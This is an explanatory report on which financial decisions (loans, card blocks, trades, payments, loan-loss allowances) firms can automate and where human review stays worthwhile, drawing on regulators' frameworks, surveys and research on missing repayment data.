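# Where AI should not replace human judgement in financial decisions

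## How financial decisions are automated and where people remain

Banks, lenders and trading firms make huge numbers of similar decisions every day, such as whether to grant a loan, stop a card payment, or buy a share at the current price. Software has helped make these decisions for decades. Lenders adopted statistical credit scores in the second half of the twentieth century, and share trading moved from telephones to computers. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to handle messier information and carry out more steps before anyone looks at the result. Each firm must therefore choose which decisions a system may make alone and which need a person.

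Four kinds of software automate financial decisions, and a single decision often involves more than one. A fixed rule is a written instruction, such as "refuse any applicant under 18". A statistical score combines several facts into one number, using weights that analysts estimate from past cases. The usual technique, logistic regression, adds up the weighted facts into a total *z* and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), so anyone who has the weights can work out by hand why one applicant scored lower than another. A machine-learning model also draws on past cases, but analysts specify much less of its form in advance. It may combine hundreds of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no splits, so the effect of income can depend on account age, debts and many other facts. An AI agent takes actions in several steps, such as placing orders or making payments, rather than only giving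 an answer.

The line between a score and machine learning is unclear. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and kept neural networks mostly for fraud. It was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. According to the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank (ECB) has since proposed that such models should generally stay out of the Act's high-risk class. Because the definition is unsettled, two banks with the same process might give different answers when surveyed about whether they use AI.

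### From loan application to decision

An applicant for a car loan enters her income, rent and debts, and the lender's software requests a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people have repaid. All of this is hard information, which a lender can record as numbers and pass on without loss. Software checks the form for gaps and contradictions. A branch employee can correct a mistyped salary and ask why last year's income fell. The applicant's explanation is soft information, which is hard to put into a database.

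A model then turns the hard information into a score, usually an estimate of the probability that she will default. Analysts build the model from past cases, called training data, and then use it on new ones, which is called deployment. If a lender starts serving freelancers after years of lending to salaried staff, the new cases differ from the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the score may be wrong without any visible sign. People choose the data and test the model beforehand, and they use the score afterwards, but nobody intervenes in the calculation of an individual score. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), none of the 13 banks let a model continue learning after deployment, so the model stays the same until staff change it.

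The model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, but managers still have to choose the cut-off above which the lender refuses a loan. Suppose a lender earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,500 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default probability of 5%, because 0.95 × €500 and 0.05 × €9,500 both equal €475. A lender that wants to grow, or one that fears a recession, may choose a different cut-off.

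Many lenders set two thresholds and have a person decide the cases that fall between them. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how this works in German banks. The bank feeds the credit bureau's score into its own traffic-light model. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who reads the file and makes the final decision. Sending a case to a human reviewer is called a referral, and an analyst's decision to depart from the model's recommendation is called an override.

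The front-desk staff who meet the customer have no authority over clear green and red results. The analyst sees the cases in which the model gives no clear result, so an applicant whom it wrongly rates a clear green or red may never reach the analyst. There are informal ways around this. One adviser told the HIIG researchers that he would never have thought the bank could offer a mortgage to some parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually.

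The last step is stating the reason for the decision. Software can list the factors that lowered the score most, and an employee can check that list, explain it and hear the applicant's objection. How hard this is depends on the model. *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (Hsu, 2024), a speech by the then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, describes a bank that studied people its standard methods had refused a credit card. An AI algorithm could have safely extended credit to a significant portion of them, but the bank could not easily explain the algorithm's decisions.

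### From trading signal to exchange

A trade starts with a signal, an indication that a price is likely to move or that a portfolio has drifted from its target. Software computes the signal from prices, company accounts or news. A portfolio manager may then consider it, or a program may turn it directly into an order, which specifies what to buy or sell, how much, and the worst acceptable price.

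Large orders move the market against the buyer, so an execution algorithm usually splits them into small pieces and submits them over minutes or hours. The trader chooses the algorithm and its limits and can change or stop it while it runs, but cannot reasonably approve each piece.

Before an order leaves the firm, an automatic check called a pre-trade control compares it with limits on size, price and total exposure, and can block it. The check takes a fraction of a second. People set the limits beforehand and can examine any order that the check has stopped. At the exchange, a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers, typically by best price and then by time of arrival. Once two orders match, staff can no longer stop that trade. They can still use a kill switch, which stops a trading system and cancels its open orders at once, and then make further trades to close any position the firm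 has acquired.

Lending and fast trading differ mainly in how much time they leave for human review. An analyst can review a loan the next day. A fast trading order may depend on a price that lasts only milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to review the order, so people control fast trading mostly through limits they set before the market opens.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution be kept separate. In lending, the estimated probability of default is a prediction and paying out the loan is an execution. An approval from the software is a recommendation if an employee considers it, but a decision if the loan is then paid out automatically, so identical software may make recommendations at one bank and decisions at another.

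### In, on and over the loop

Three terms describe where people stand in relation to an automated system.

| Term | Meaning | In lending | In trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect | An analyst decides each yellow case | A portfolio manager releases each order |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical means to step in | Staff watch live approvals and can suspend them | A trader watches an execution algorithm and can stop it |
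| Human over the loop | People set the system's goals and limits and review its results in aggregate, not case by case | A committee sets cut-offs and studies default rates | A committee sets exposure limits and studies losses |

Firms use the term "human in the loop" loosely. In the ECB's workshops, banks called the human in the loop central to their processes, but some meant only that an employee would explain a credit decision if the customer asked. That employee does not approve the decision, so is not in the loop in the sense above. HIIG also found that lending involves several people at different stages, rather than the single person the term suggests, and that none of them has a complete overview of the process.

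### What judgement means

Part of human judgement is using facts that the model was not given. The HIIG study mentions a sudden change in income because of parental benefits, and property that could serve as alternative collateral. Another part is noticing that a case is unusual, even before knowing what to do about it. For example, a trader who sees a share fall by a fifth on no news may suspect a faulty price feed and hold the order back.

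Judgement also means weighing conflicting aims. The bank in Hsu's story could lend to more people or make only decisions it could explain. Even with a more accurate model, its managers would still have had to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Hsu cites the case of Jake Moffat, who booked a flight after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement refund afterwards. The airline argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had told him, and a Canadian tribunal ruled against it. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026) summarised the position of ECB banking supervision as "AI does not dilute responsibility." It is harder to answer for a system without understanding how it works. In a British survey of autumn 2026, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their AI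 systems from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to the Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026).

People do not always exercise judgement well. The HIIG researchers warn that employees' prejudices about particular life circumstances can distort an assessment. Some staff they interviewed did not know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, and the researchers saw a risk that such employees would accept recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much.

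### How delegation grows

Firms rarely hand over a decision all at once. Hsu divides the process into three stages, using electronic trading as an example. Computers were first an *input*, giving traders prices, valuations and forecasts while the traders did the rest. They then became a *co-pilot*, guiding traders' actions and letting them work faster and use more complex strategies. In the last stage, they became an *agent*, with algorithms buying and selling by themselves on instructions that programmers had coded. Hsu's use of "agent" is broader than the definition of an AI agent above, because it includes trading programs that follow fixed instructions.

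Each stage of automation needs different controls. When software only shows information on a screen, a trader can catch a wrong number before acting on it. Algorithms that trade by themselves have made flash crashes, which are sudden steep falls in prices, a much greater danger, and Hsu argues that they need far more sophisticated controls. He expects AI in banking to go through the same stages, with the harm from weak controls rising steeply at each one.

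Hsu's remedy is a gate between stages. A bank decides in advance where it will pause, and does not go on until the controls work and it is clear who is accountable. He argues for setting the gates early because of competitive pressure. In derivatives before 2008 and in crypto before 2022, he says, firms that feared being left behind lost any objective sense of when to slow down. The OCC, his former agency, is still concerned with how much banks delegate to AI. Its November 2026 guidance for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), covers banks' everyday use of AI.

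Hsu calls the stages conceptual, and one firm can occupy all of them at once. In the German banks, the same traffic-light model works as an agent when an applicant gets a green light and as an input when the applicant gets a yellow. A bank can also drift from co-pilot to agent without passing through a gate or deciding to, if its reviewers are so busy that they approve whatever they are shown.

### How far automation has gone

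The newest official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the samples differ. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents:

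| AI agents at UK firms, October 2026 | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use agents for decision support | 80% |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Use or plan within a year to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes | at most 9% for any of these |

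The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. Nearly all firms have agents, but very few let them move money. 凤凰网, citing a *Financial Times* report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions on its own.

Conventional algorithms reached the last of Hsu's stages years ago, and a firm can forbid AI to choose its trades while software executes most of its orders without human involvement. The 2% figure for full autonomy in the 2026 survey isn't directly comparable with the previous survey's. In 2024, The Stack reported, about one in 50 AI use cases involved fully autonomous decisions and 55% involved some automated decision-making. The 2026 figure is a share of firms rather than use cases, and it covers only their agents.

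The picture is patchier for lending. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to Machado, but that includes coding and contract review. The ECB's workshops covered banks that supervisors had picked because they already reported using AI. At these banks, AI models supported human credit decisions, except for small retail loans, which the banks often automated. HIIG found that German creditworthiness checks still ran mostly on rigid if-then rules. Worldwide, 54% of firms were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Its respondents included more fintechs than traditional institutions, and a pilot may not be used to make decisions about real customers.

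Vendors' surveys point to faster change. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the software companies SAS and Microsoft with the research firm FT Longitude. It found that 76% of banks expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. This forecast deserves less weight than the regulators' counts of what firms have deployed, because it reflects executives' expectations and comes from companies that sell AI to banks. The survey also found that 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off an AI model that crosses preset limits, and without one a person on the loop can monitor the model but not stop it.

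## Sorting decisions by what an error would cost

Firms don't have enough reviewers to check every decision their software makes, so managers have to choose where review will help most. It makes sense to ask first what happens when the system gets a case wrong, and then whether a person could do anything about it.

### How bad an error is, and for whom

Decisions can be sorted first by how much harm an error could do. A lender that wrongly approves a $3,000 loan can lose about $3,000, and an analyst who spent two hours on every such application might cost more than she saved. A $3 million loan justifies days of work. But the size of the harm per case can mislead when a system repeats the same mistake. If a pricing model overcharges 100,000 borrowers by $50 each, the total is $5 million, yet nobody reading a single file would notice the error. Staff find errors like this by studying results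 in aggregate, which is a job for a human over the loop.

Reversibility matters almost as much. A bank can lift a mistaken card block in minutes, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster who moves the money on within the hour. The harder an action is to undo, the stronger the case for having a person approve it first. When an action is easy to undo, a phone line that customers can get through to may protect them better than prior review. Some errors are reversible for the bank but not for the customer. If a bank reconsiders a mortgage refusal a week later, the seller may already have found another buyer. Somebody also has to notice an error before the bank can correct it, and a creditworthy applicant who is refused usually goes elsewhere.

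Errors also differ in who bears the harm. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has good reason to look for loans it should have refused. Wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant but costs the lender only the profit on that loan. Better Markets (2026), a US group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August that AI is mainly an economic matter of who benefits, who pays and who is accountable. A firm that counts only its own losses will check too little for errors that harm other people.

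Those outsiders can include the whole market. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, which is how easily investors can sell without moving the price. The committee considered what might happen when many AI agents respond to similar information. A reviewer inside one firm can do little about this, because each sell order looks reasonable by itself and he cannot see that agents at twenty other firms are about to send the same one. Limits on the size and pace of trading address the danger more directly.

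### What a person could do about it

Case-by-case approval is less practical when volume is high. If a bank handles a million card payments a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each, the bank needs more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. But high volume also lets staff measure the error rate precisely from a sample. When a firm makes a decision only four times a year, staff have too few cases to do this, so they have to examine each one closely.

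When a system acts too fast for people to review each case, as in fast trading, its errors can also pile up faster than anyone can react. A faulty program that sends 50 orders a second will have sent 3,000 by the time a trader has spent a minute working out what the alarm means. This is a further reason to rely on preset limits and a kill switch.

The more a system can do without approval, the more damage an error can do before a person sees it. If a language model drafts a payment instruction for a clerk, an error can waste the clerk's time, but if the model also has the bank's authority to send the payment, the error can lose the money.

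A duty to give reasons is some reason to keep a person involved. US law requires lenders to explain specifically and accurately the principal reasons for refusing credit or charging more (FinRegLab, 2026). Software can draft those reasons, so the duty calls for a person to check them, but not necessarily to make the decision. The EU's AI Act goes further and classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

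Finally, the reviewer needs enough time, and information that the model lacked. An analyst who can phone a business owner about a bad year may learn something new, but one who has forty seconds and the same figures the model used can only accept the model's output or guess. If the reviewer lacks either time or new information, severe harm is still a reason for caution, but the firm needs a safeguard other than review. It might lower the maximum amount, delay the action, or decide not to automate it at all.

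These considerations often conflict, and a single scale from low to high risk hides the conflict. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes such a scale. A firm describes how an AI system will affect people, assesses the risk, and then chooses a form of oversight to match. High- and medium-risk systems get a human in the loop, and low-risk ones get a human on the loop. Above both is a "human in command", who keeps ultimate authority over the system, much like a human over the loop. The paper's example of on-the-loop oversight in finance is fraud detection, because monitoring does not slow it down. But the need for speed does not make fraud detection low-risk. A wrongly blocked card can leave a traveller unable to pay for a hotel. Banks leave card blocks to software because human review would come too late, so they have to reduce the harm by other means.

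### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's supervisory framework, issued on 4 November 2026, is the most detailed official attempt to sort AI uses in this way. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of that autumn, but the term covers the same technologies as "AI". The framework applies mainly to generative AI, which produces text and other content, and to AI agents. For other models, such as a conventional credit score, examiners have separate guidance on model risk.

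The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests that banks classify a use by those consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (how much power to act the bank has handed over), rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

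Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that a bank might weigh, including the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy, the scope of its permissions and how well staff can explain its output. Weighing explainability partly means weighing technical sophistication, since complex models are usually harder to explain. A bank may assess these factors before deployment and again after any material change. It may also write down what an agent may and may not do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it.

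The OCC uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" in the senses given earlier. A person on the loop must have the practical ability to intervene. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, the in-the-loop definition does not similarly require that approval be practical, so a hurried clerk who approves everything could satisfy it. Banks may adjust the level of human involvement according to a use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm but would be hidden by an average.

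The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. For uses with greater consequences, the OCC lists five responses: tighter restrictions on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures. Only one of these involves a person watching the system, so a bank with few skilled reviewers can rely on the other four.

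If a bank counts human oversight when it rates the risk of an AI use, its reasoning can become circular. It might rate an AI payment agent as low-risk because a clerk approves each payment, then use that rating to justify giving the clerk less time. One way to avoid this is to rate each use twice, once without the reviewer and once with. The larger the gap between the two ratings, the more the bank is relying on the reviewer, and the more evidence it should want that the reviewer catches errors.

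The OCC describes the framework as a resource for examiners that creates no enforceable standards, and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In practice the framework may be closer to a requirement than this suggests, because a bank that knows what an examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes a precedent in which the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, concluded that the regulators' earlier guidance on model risk was legally a rule, even though it was labelled guidance.

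### Too weak or too heavy

Better Markets considers the OCC's framework too weak, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group says that a model can reject a creditworthy applicant without a clear reason, and that the OCC leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil, its director of economic growth and financial stability, said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. He also called it inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits banks set on its use. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

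The complaint about borrowers is the strongest. The OCC does acknowledge, in Morrison Foerster's summary, that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain, and banks still have legal duties to applicants. But each bank interprets "consequence" for itself. One mistaken refusal of a $5,000 loan has almost no consequence for a bank with billions in assets, while the applicant may lose the car that gets her to work. If the bank considered only its own losses, it would put both the loan and the refusal in the lowest tier.

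Basil's point about boards is only partly right. The framework gives the board and senior management a role, but it says they *may* identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities, not that they must. His charge of inconsistency is easier to understand. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the governance section suggests that boards may set one.

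Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, worries more about rules that are too heavy. She chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, and started the committee's work on recommended practices for AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) argued that governance should depend on what a firm uses AI for and whether that use is material to its business or legal obligations. She said supervisors should supervise lower-risk uses less strictly, and that controls suited to a large institution with complex systems are not appropriate for a small one with simple systems. A week later, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion*, she said supervision should not hinder banks from adopting AI, because the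 technology can contribute to financial inclusion.

Strict controls on a model can also harm people who go unnoticed, such as the creditworthy card applicants in Hsu's example. Better Markets concedes part of this point. Its *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the FSB, praises the observation that *not* adopting AI can itself create risk, for example in monitoring fraud.

Bowman and Better Markets disagree less than their tone suggests. Bowman wants to keep safeguards for higher-risk applications, and neither side argues for treating a drafting tool like a lending model. They differ over how to judge what is material. Bowman looks at the firm's operations, legal obligations and size, whereas Better Markets starts from the borrower. A bank's size is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork and how many committees it needs, but a poor guide to how carefully it should handle a mortgage refusal,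 because the family loses the same house whatever the bank's size.

### Accountability without a person in every loop

Some officials doubt that having a person in every loop is the right aim. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability. The FSB's June 2026 draft has a similar emphasis. The first four of its twelve recommended practices concern governance across the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The practices are not binding. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains that the FSB drew them from what banks and insurers already do.

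One argument for this view is that reviewers often cannot do what firms ask of them. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green, who wrote in 2022 that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green feared that a nominal human check would make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and proposed that institutions oversee them instead of individuals. Another argument is that reviewers can be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing. Kandikatla and Radeljić also discuss the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for an opaque system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A junior analyst who approves 300 model decisions a day can do little to prevent an error and could easily be blamed for it. Making a senior executive answerable puts the blame on someone who can change the staffing, the limits or the model.

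Accountability mostly works after the event. The prospect of punishment may lead an executive to build better controls, but it will not recover a payment that has already been sent. Accountability also depends on the executive knowing what the regulator expects. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the Financial Conduct Authority's recent findings on good practice in the use of AI did little to clarify this. British rules already make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of their firms, so vague expectations are a practical problem for them.

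A firm can make a senior person accountable for every automated decision and have that person decide which ones also need individual approval. The case for relying on accountability alone is strongest for card payments and order execution, where individual approval would be impossible or meaningless, and weakest for rare and irreversible actions, which a second reviewer might stop.

### When review pays for itself

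A manager can put rough numbers on the choice. Reviewing every case pays if

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of review + harm from wrong overrides.

A reviewer who can correct the system's errors can also reverse its correct decisions. The harm from these wrong overrides is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses, multiplied by the loss from each. Managers often forget this term.

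Suppose a bank's system makes errors in 4% of cases and each error costs $30,000. A review costs $150, perhaps two hours of an analyst's time. The analyst catches 30% of the errors but wrongly reverses 0.5% of the correct decisions, and each wrong reversal also costs $30,000. In 10,000 cases there are 400 errors, of which the analyst catches 120, saving $3.6 million. She also reverses 48 of the 9,600 correct decisions, losing $1.44 million, and reviewing all 10,000 cases costs $1.5 million. The bank saves a net $660,000, or $66 a case.

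If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, the saving falls to $2.4 million and the bank loses $54 a case. The break-even point is 24.5%. Few managers could say whether their reviewers catch a fifth of errors or a third, but in this example review is worth its cost only at the higher rate. Studies have found that human discretion sometimes improves decisions and sometimes worsens them, so a manager cannot assume the higher rate.

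Changing the other numbers shows what else matters:

| Error rate | Loss per error | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly reversed | Net result per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $30,000 | 30% | 0.5% | +$66 |
| 4% | $30,000 | 20% | 0.5% | −$54 |
| 4% | $30,000 | 30% | 1% | −$78 |
| 1% | $30,000 | 30% | 0.5% | −$209 |
| 12% | $30,000 | 20% | 0.5% | +$438 |
| 4% | $300,000 | 20% | 0.5% | +$810 |

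If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, the analyst would have to catch nearly every error for the bank to break even, because she also reviews many correct decisions and will wrongly overturn some of them. If the model is wrong in 12% of cases, even the weaker analyst is well worth her cost. A bank therefore gains more by identifying the group of cases its model often gets wrong and referring those to a person than by spreading reviewers thinly over all cases.

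Higher stakes usually strengthen the case for human review, but only if the reviewer prevents more harm than she causes. Suppose an analyst reviews 10,000 AI decisions, 400 of which are wrong. If she corrects 20% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions, she fixes 80 and spoils 96. If every mistake costs the same, her review increases the total loss by an amount that grows with the cost of each mistake.

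The formula's result also depends on whose losses it includes. When an analyst turns down a good borrower, the lender may lose $3,000 in profit, not $30,000. If so, even the analyst who catches only 20% of errors earns the lender about $76 a case. But this calculation leaves out what refusal costs the 48 borrowers. A lender could honestly conclude that its reviewers pay for themselves even though they make customers as a group worse off.

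### When nobody can count the errors

The formula needs an error rate, and some decisions have no useful one. One example is a bank's loan-loss allowance, the money it sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. US banks estimate it under an accounting rule called Current Expected Credit Losses. The estimate directly affects reported profit, but the bank may not learn for years how accurate it was.

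For *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Lugo (2026) interviewed accounting advisers about how banks now divide this work between AI and people. AI does the routine tasks of refreshing borrowers' credit scores, updating collateral values, checking whether a property is up for sale and comparing the terms in loan documents. People still decide the size of the allowance. Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly said that AI can certainly produce a number, but that explaining it afterwards is difficult. Auditors and regulators need to know which factors the system considered, how they led to the estimate and why the result differs between loans. Nachand expected that banks would have to run AI estimates alongside their existing methods for a long time before regulators fully trusted the AI.

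These interviews are good evidence of what banks do, but they do not show that people set better allowances. Nachand had never seen a bank correct its accounts because of bad data in an AI loss model, and he thought data errors could just as easily come from manual entry. Banks also still use largely the same statistical models for the core calculations. The argument for a person here is that the decision is large and infrequent, staff have time to think, and someone must defend the result to an auditor. Staff may also know things that past data do not contain, such as a local factory's plan to close.

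### Eight decisions

The criteria sometimes justify treating the two possible outcomes of a decision differently. A bank can easily release a suspicious payment it has held but can't easily recover one it has sent, so it can let software stop a large payment but require a person to release it. A mortgage applicant bears most of the harm from a mistaken refusal and has few ways to discover the mistake, which is a reason to have a person review refusals even if the bank approves clear cases automatically.

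In trading, nobody can usefully approve each small order, but a person should approve changes of strategy, which determine thousands of later orders and can usually wait a day. Small-business loans need a person's review mainly because the owner often knows things that the accounts do not show. For small personal loans, full review of every application would cost too much, so people should set the cut-offs and hear disputes.

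The roles below are starting points. A firm that finds its reviewers catch few errors should change the role or give them better information.

| Decision | Harm from an error | Who mainly bears it | Time and volume | Starting role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card block | Usually small and quick to reverse | Cardholder | Seconds; very high volume | On the loop, with a fast route to staff who can lift the block |
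| Small personal loan | Small for the lender, sometimes serious for the applicant | Lender if it approves wrongly, applicant if it refuses wrongly | Minutes; high volume | Over the loop, with referral of unclear or disputed cases |
| Mortgage refusal | Large; the applicant may lose the home | Applicant | Days; moderate volume | In the loop before the refusal goes out |
| Small-business loan | Large, and hard to reverse once the money is spent | Lender and business owner | Days; moderate volume | In the loop, with time to speak to the owner |
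| Loan-loss allowance | Very large; misstates profit and may stay hidden for years | Shareholders and, in a crisis, creditors | Weeks; a few times a year | In the loop; AI gathers the data and people set the figure |
| Order execution | Small per order, but builds up fast and is hard to undo | Trading firm, its clients and the market | Milliseconds; very high volume | On the loop, with pre-trade controls and a kill switch |
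| Change of trading strategy | Large; affects every later order | Trading firm, its clients and the market | Days; rare | In the loop before deployment |
| Large payment | Very large and often irreversible | Bank or its customer | Minutes to hours; low volume | In the loop before release; software may hold the payment by itself |

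## Why training data cannot cover every situation

Most of the roles in that table assume that a person will sometimes be right where the software is wrong. People who defend this assumption usually say that a model reflects only the past cases behind it, while new cases can always be different. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. A model's output depends on patterns in its training data.
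2. The training data leave out some situations that the firm will meet.
3. In those situations the model is unreliable.
4. A person would judge those situations better.
5. The firm should therefore have a person decide them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. Models are often unreliable outside their training data, although they sometimes extrapolate well. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a person would do better, which does not follow from the earlier steps. A gap in the data is evidence that the model may be wrong, but not that a loan officer would be right.

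How much a person can help depends on why the data fall short. Outcomes may be missing, an event may be too rare, conditions may have changed, or people may be reacting to the model itself.

### Missing outcomes

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem, using "label" to mean a recorded outcome. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

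Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 6,000, of whom 240 (4%) default. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4%, if all 4,000 refused applicants had repaid, to 42.4%, if they had all defaulted. The lender's records can't narrow this range because they don't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. A million more applications handled in the same way would leave the range just as wide.

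Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, proves a general version of this result. The range narrows only if somebody adds information or an assumption. Mansouri's assumption is a number, Γ (gamma), which limits how far the odds of default can differ between approved and refused applicants who look the same on paper. If approved applicants default with probability *p*, the probability for refused ones must lie between

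*p* / (*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) and Γ*p* / (1 − *p* + Γ*p*).

For simplicity, this example assumes that all 10,000 applicants look alike on paper. With Γ = 1, refused applicants would default as often as approved ones, and the overall rate is 4%. With Γ = 2, the overall rate lies between 3.2% and 5.5%, and with Γ = 5, between 2.7% and 9.3%. Finding the right Γ requires knowing how the lender chose its borrowers, or additional outcome data, because the lender's existing records are not enough to determine it.

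Gaps in training data can affect which model a lender chooses. Mansouri studied 390,644 applications to the US online lender LendingClub from 2012. Nearly half had credit scores below 660, the lender's minimum, and LendingClub made no loans in that group. Mansouri compared three models by the average of their worst 5% of prediction errors. A logistic regression that gave defaults double weight ranked best on approved loans but worst on estimates for all applicants. Those estimates rely on extrapolating below 660, so the second ranking isn't certain either. But a manager who compared the models only on approved loans would not have seen that the ranking might change.

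Lenders have no repayment data for the applicants they refused, so for decades they have tried to estimate how those applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another, called parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes each band would default somewhat more often than approved applicants with similar scores. A third gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones.

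Researchers can rarely test methods that account for refused applicants, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. The researchers tried nine methods, and only four did better than ignoring the refused applicants. Counting all refused applicants as defaulters did worst. The researchers' own method did best, and at the lender's usual approval rates it cut the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

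The researchers acknowledge that this gain is modest. They found a larger gain from evaluating models properly. In one of their simulations, testing a model on accepted applicants gave an estimate that 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was about 21%.

Some methods of correcting for the missing repayment records of rejected applicants need a fact that helps to predict repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows why such a fact is hard to find. Bücker reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank from a 2013 study he co-wrote. The bank accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Because nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate of all applicants could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%. The earlier study relied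 on how long applicants had lived at their address, because this barely affected acceptance, but Bücker now finds that it barely predicted repayment either. None of the bank's 13 facts about applicants met both requirements, partly because a bank that is trying to pick good borrowers will use whatever predicts repayment.

Differences between loan officers can narrow the gap in data about refused applicants. A lenient officer approves some people whom a stricter colleague would have refused, and the lender can then see whether they repay. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare models with human decision-makers. This cannot work for applicants whom every officer refuses, such as those below LendingClub's minimum score.

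Officers can also make the gap harder to correct. When an officer overrides a score because of information that never enters the database, analysts can no longer reconstruct why some outcomes are missing. This can make the next model harder to build even if the override was right. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who manually refuse applicants with good scores because they have a court judgment against them.

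The officer hasn't seen the outcomes missing from the model's data either. Someone who has refused freelancers for twenty years has never seen one of those applicants repay, so nothing has corrected his opinion of them. For a whole group of refused applicants, the best remedy is usually to lend to a few of them at random and accept the losses, as Monedo did. An officer's judgement helps when she has evidence about the particular applicant, such as a signed contract for next year's work.

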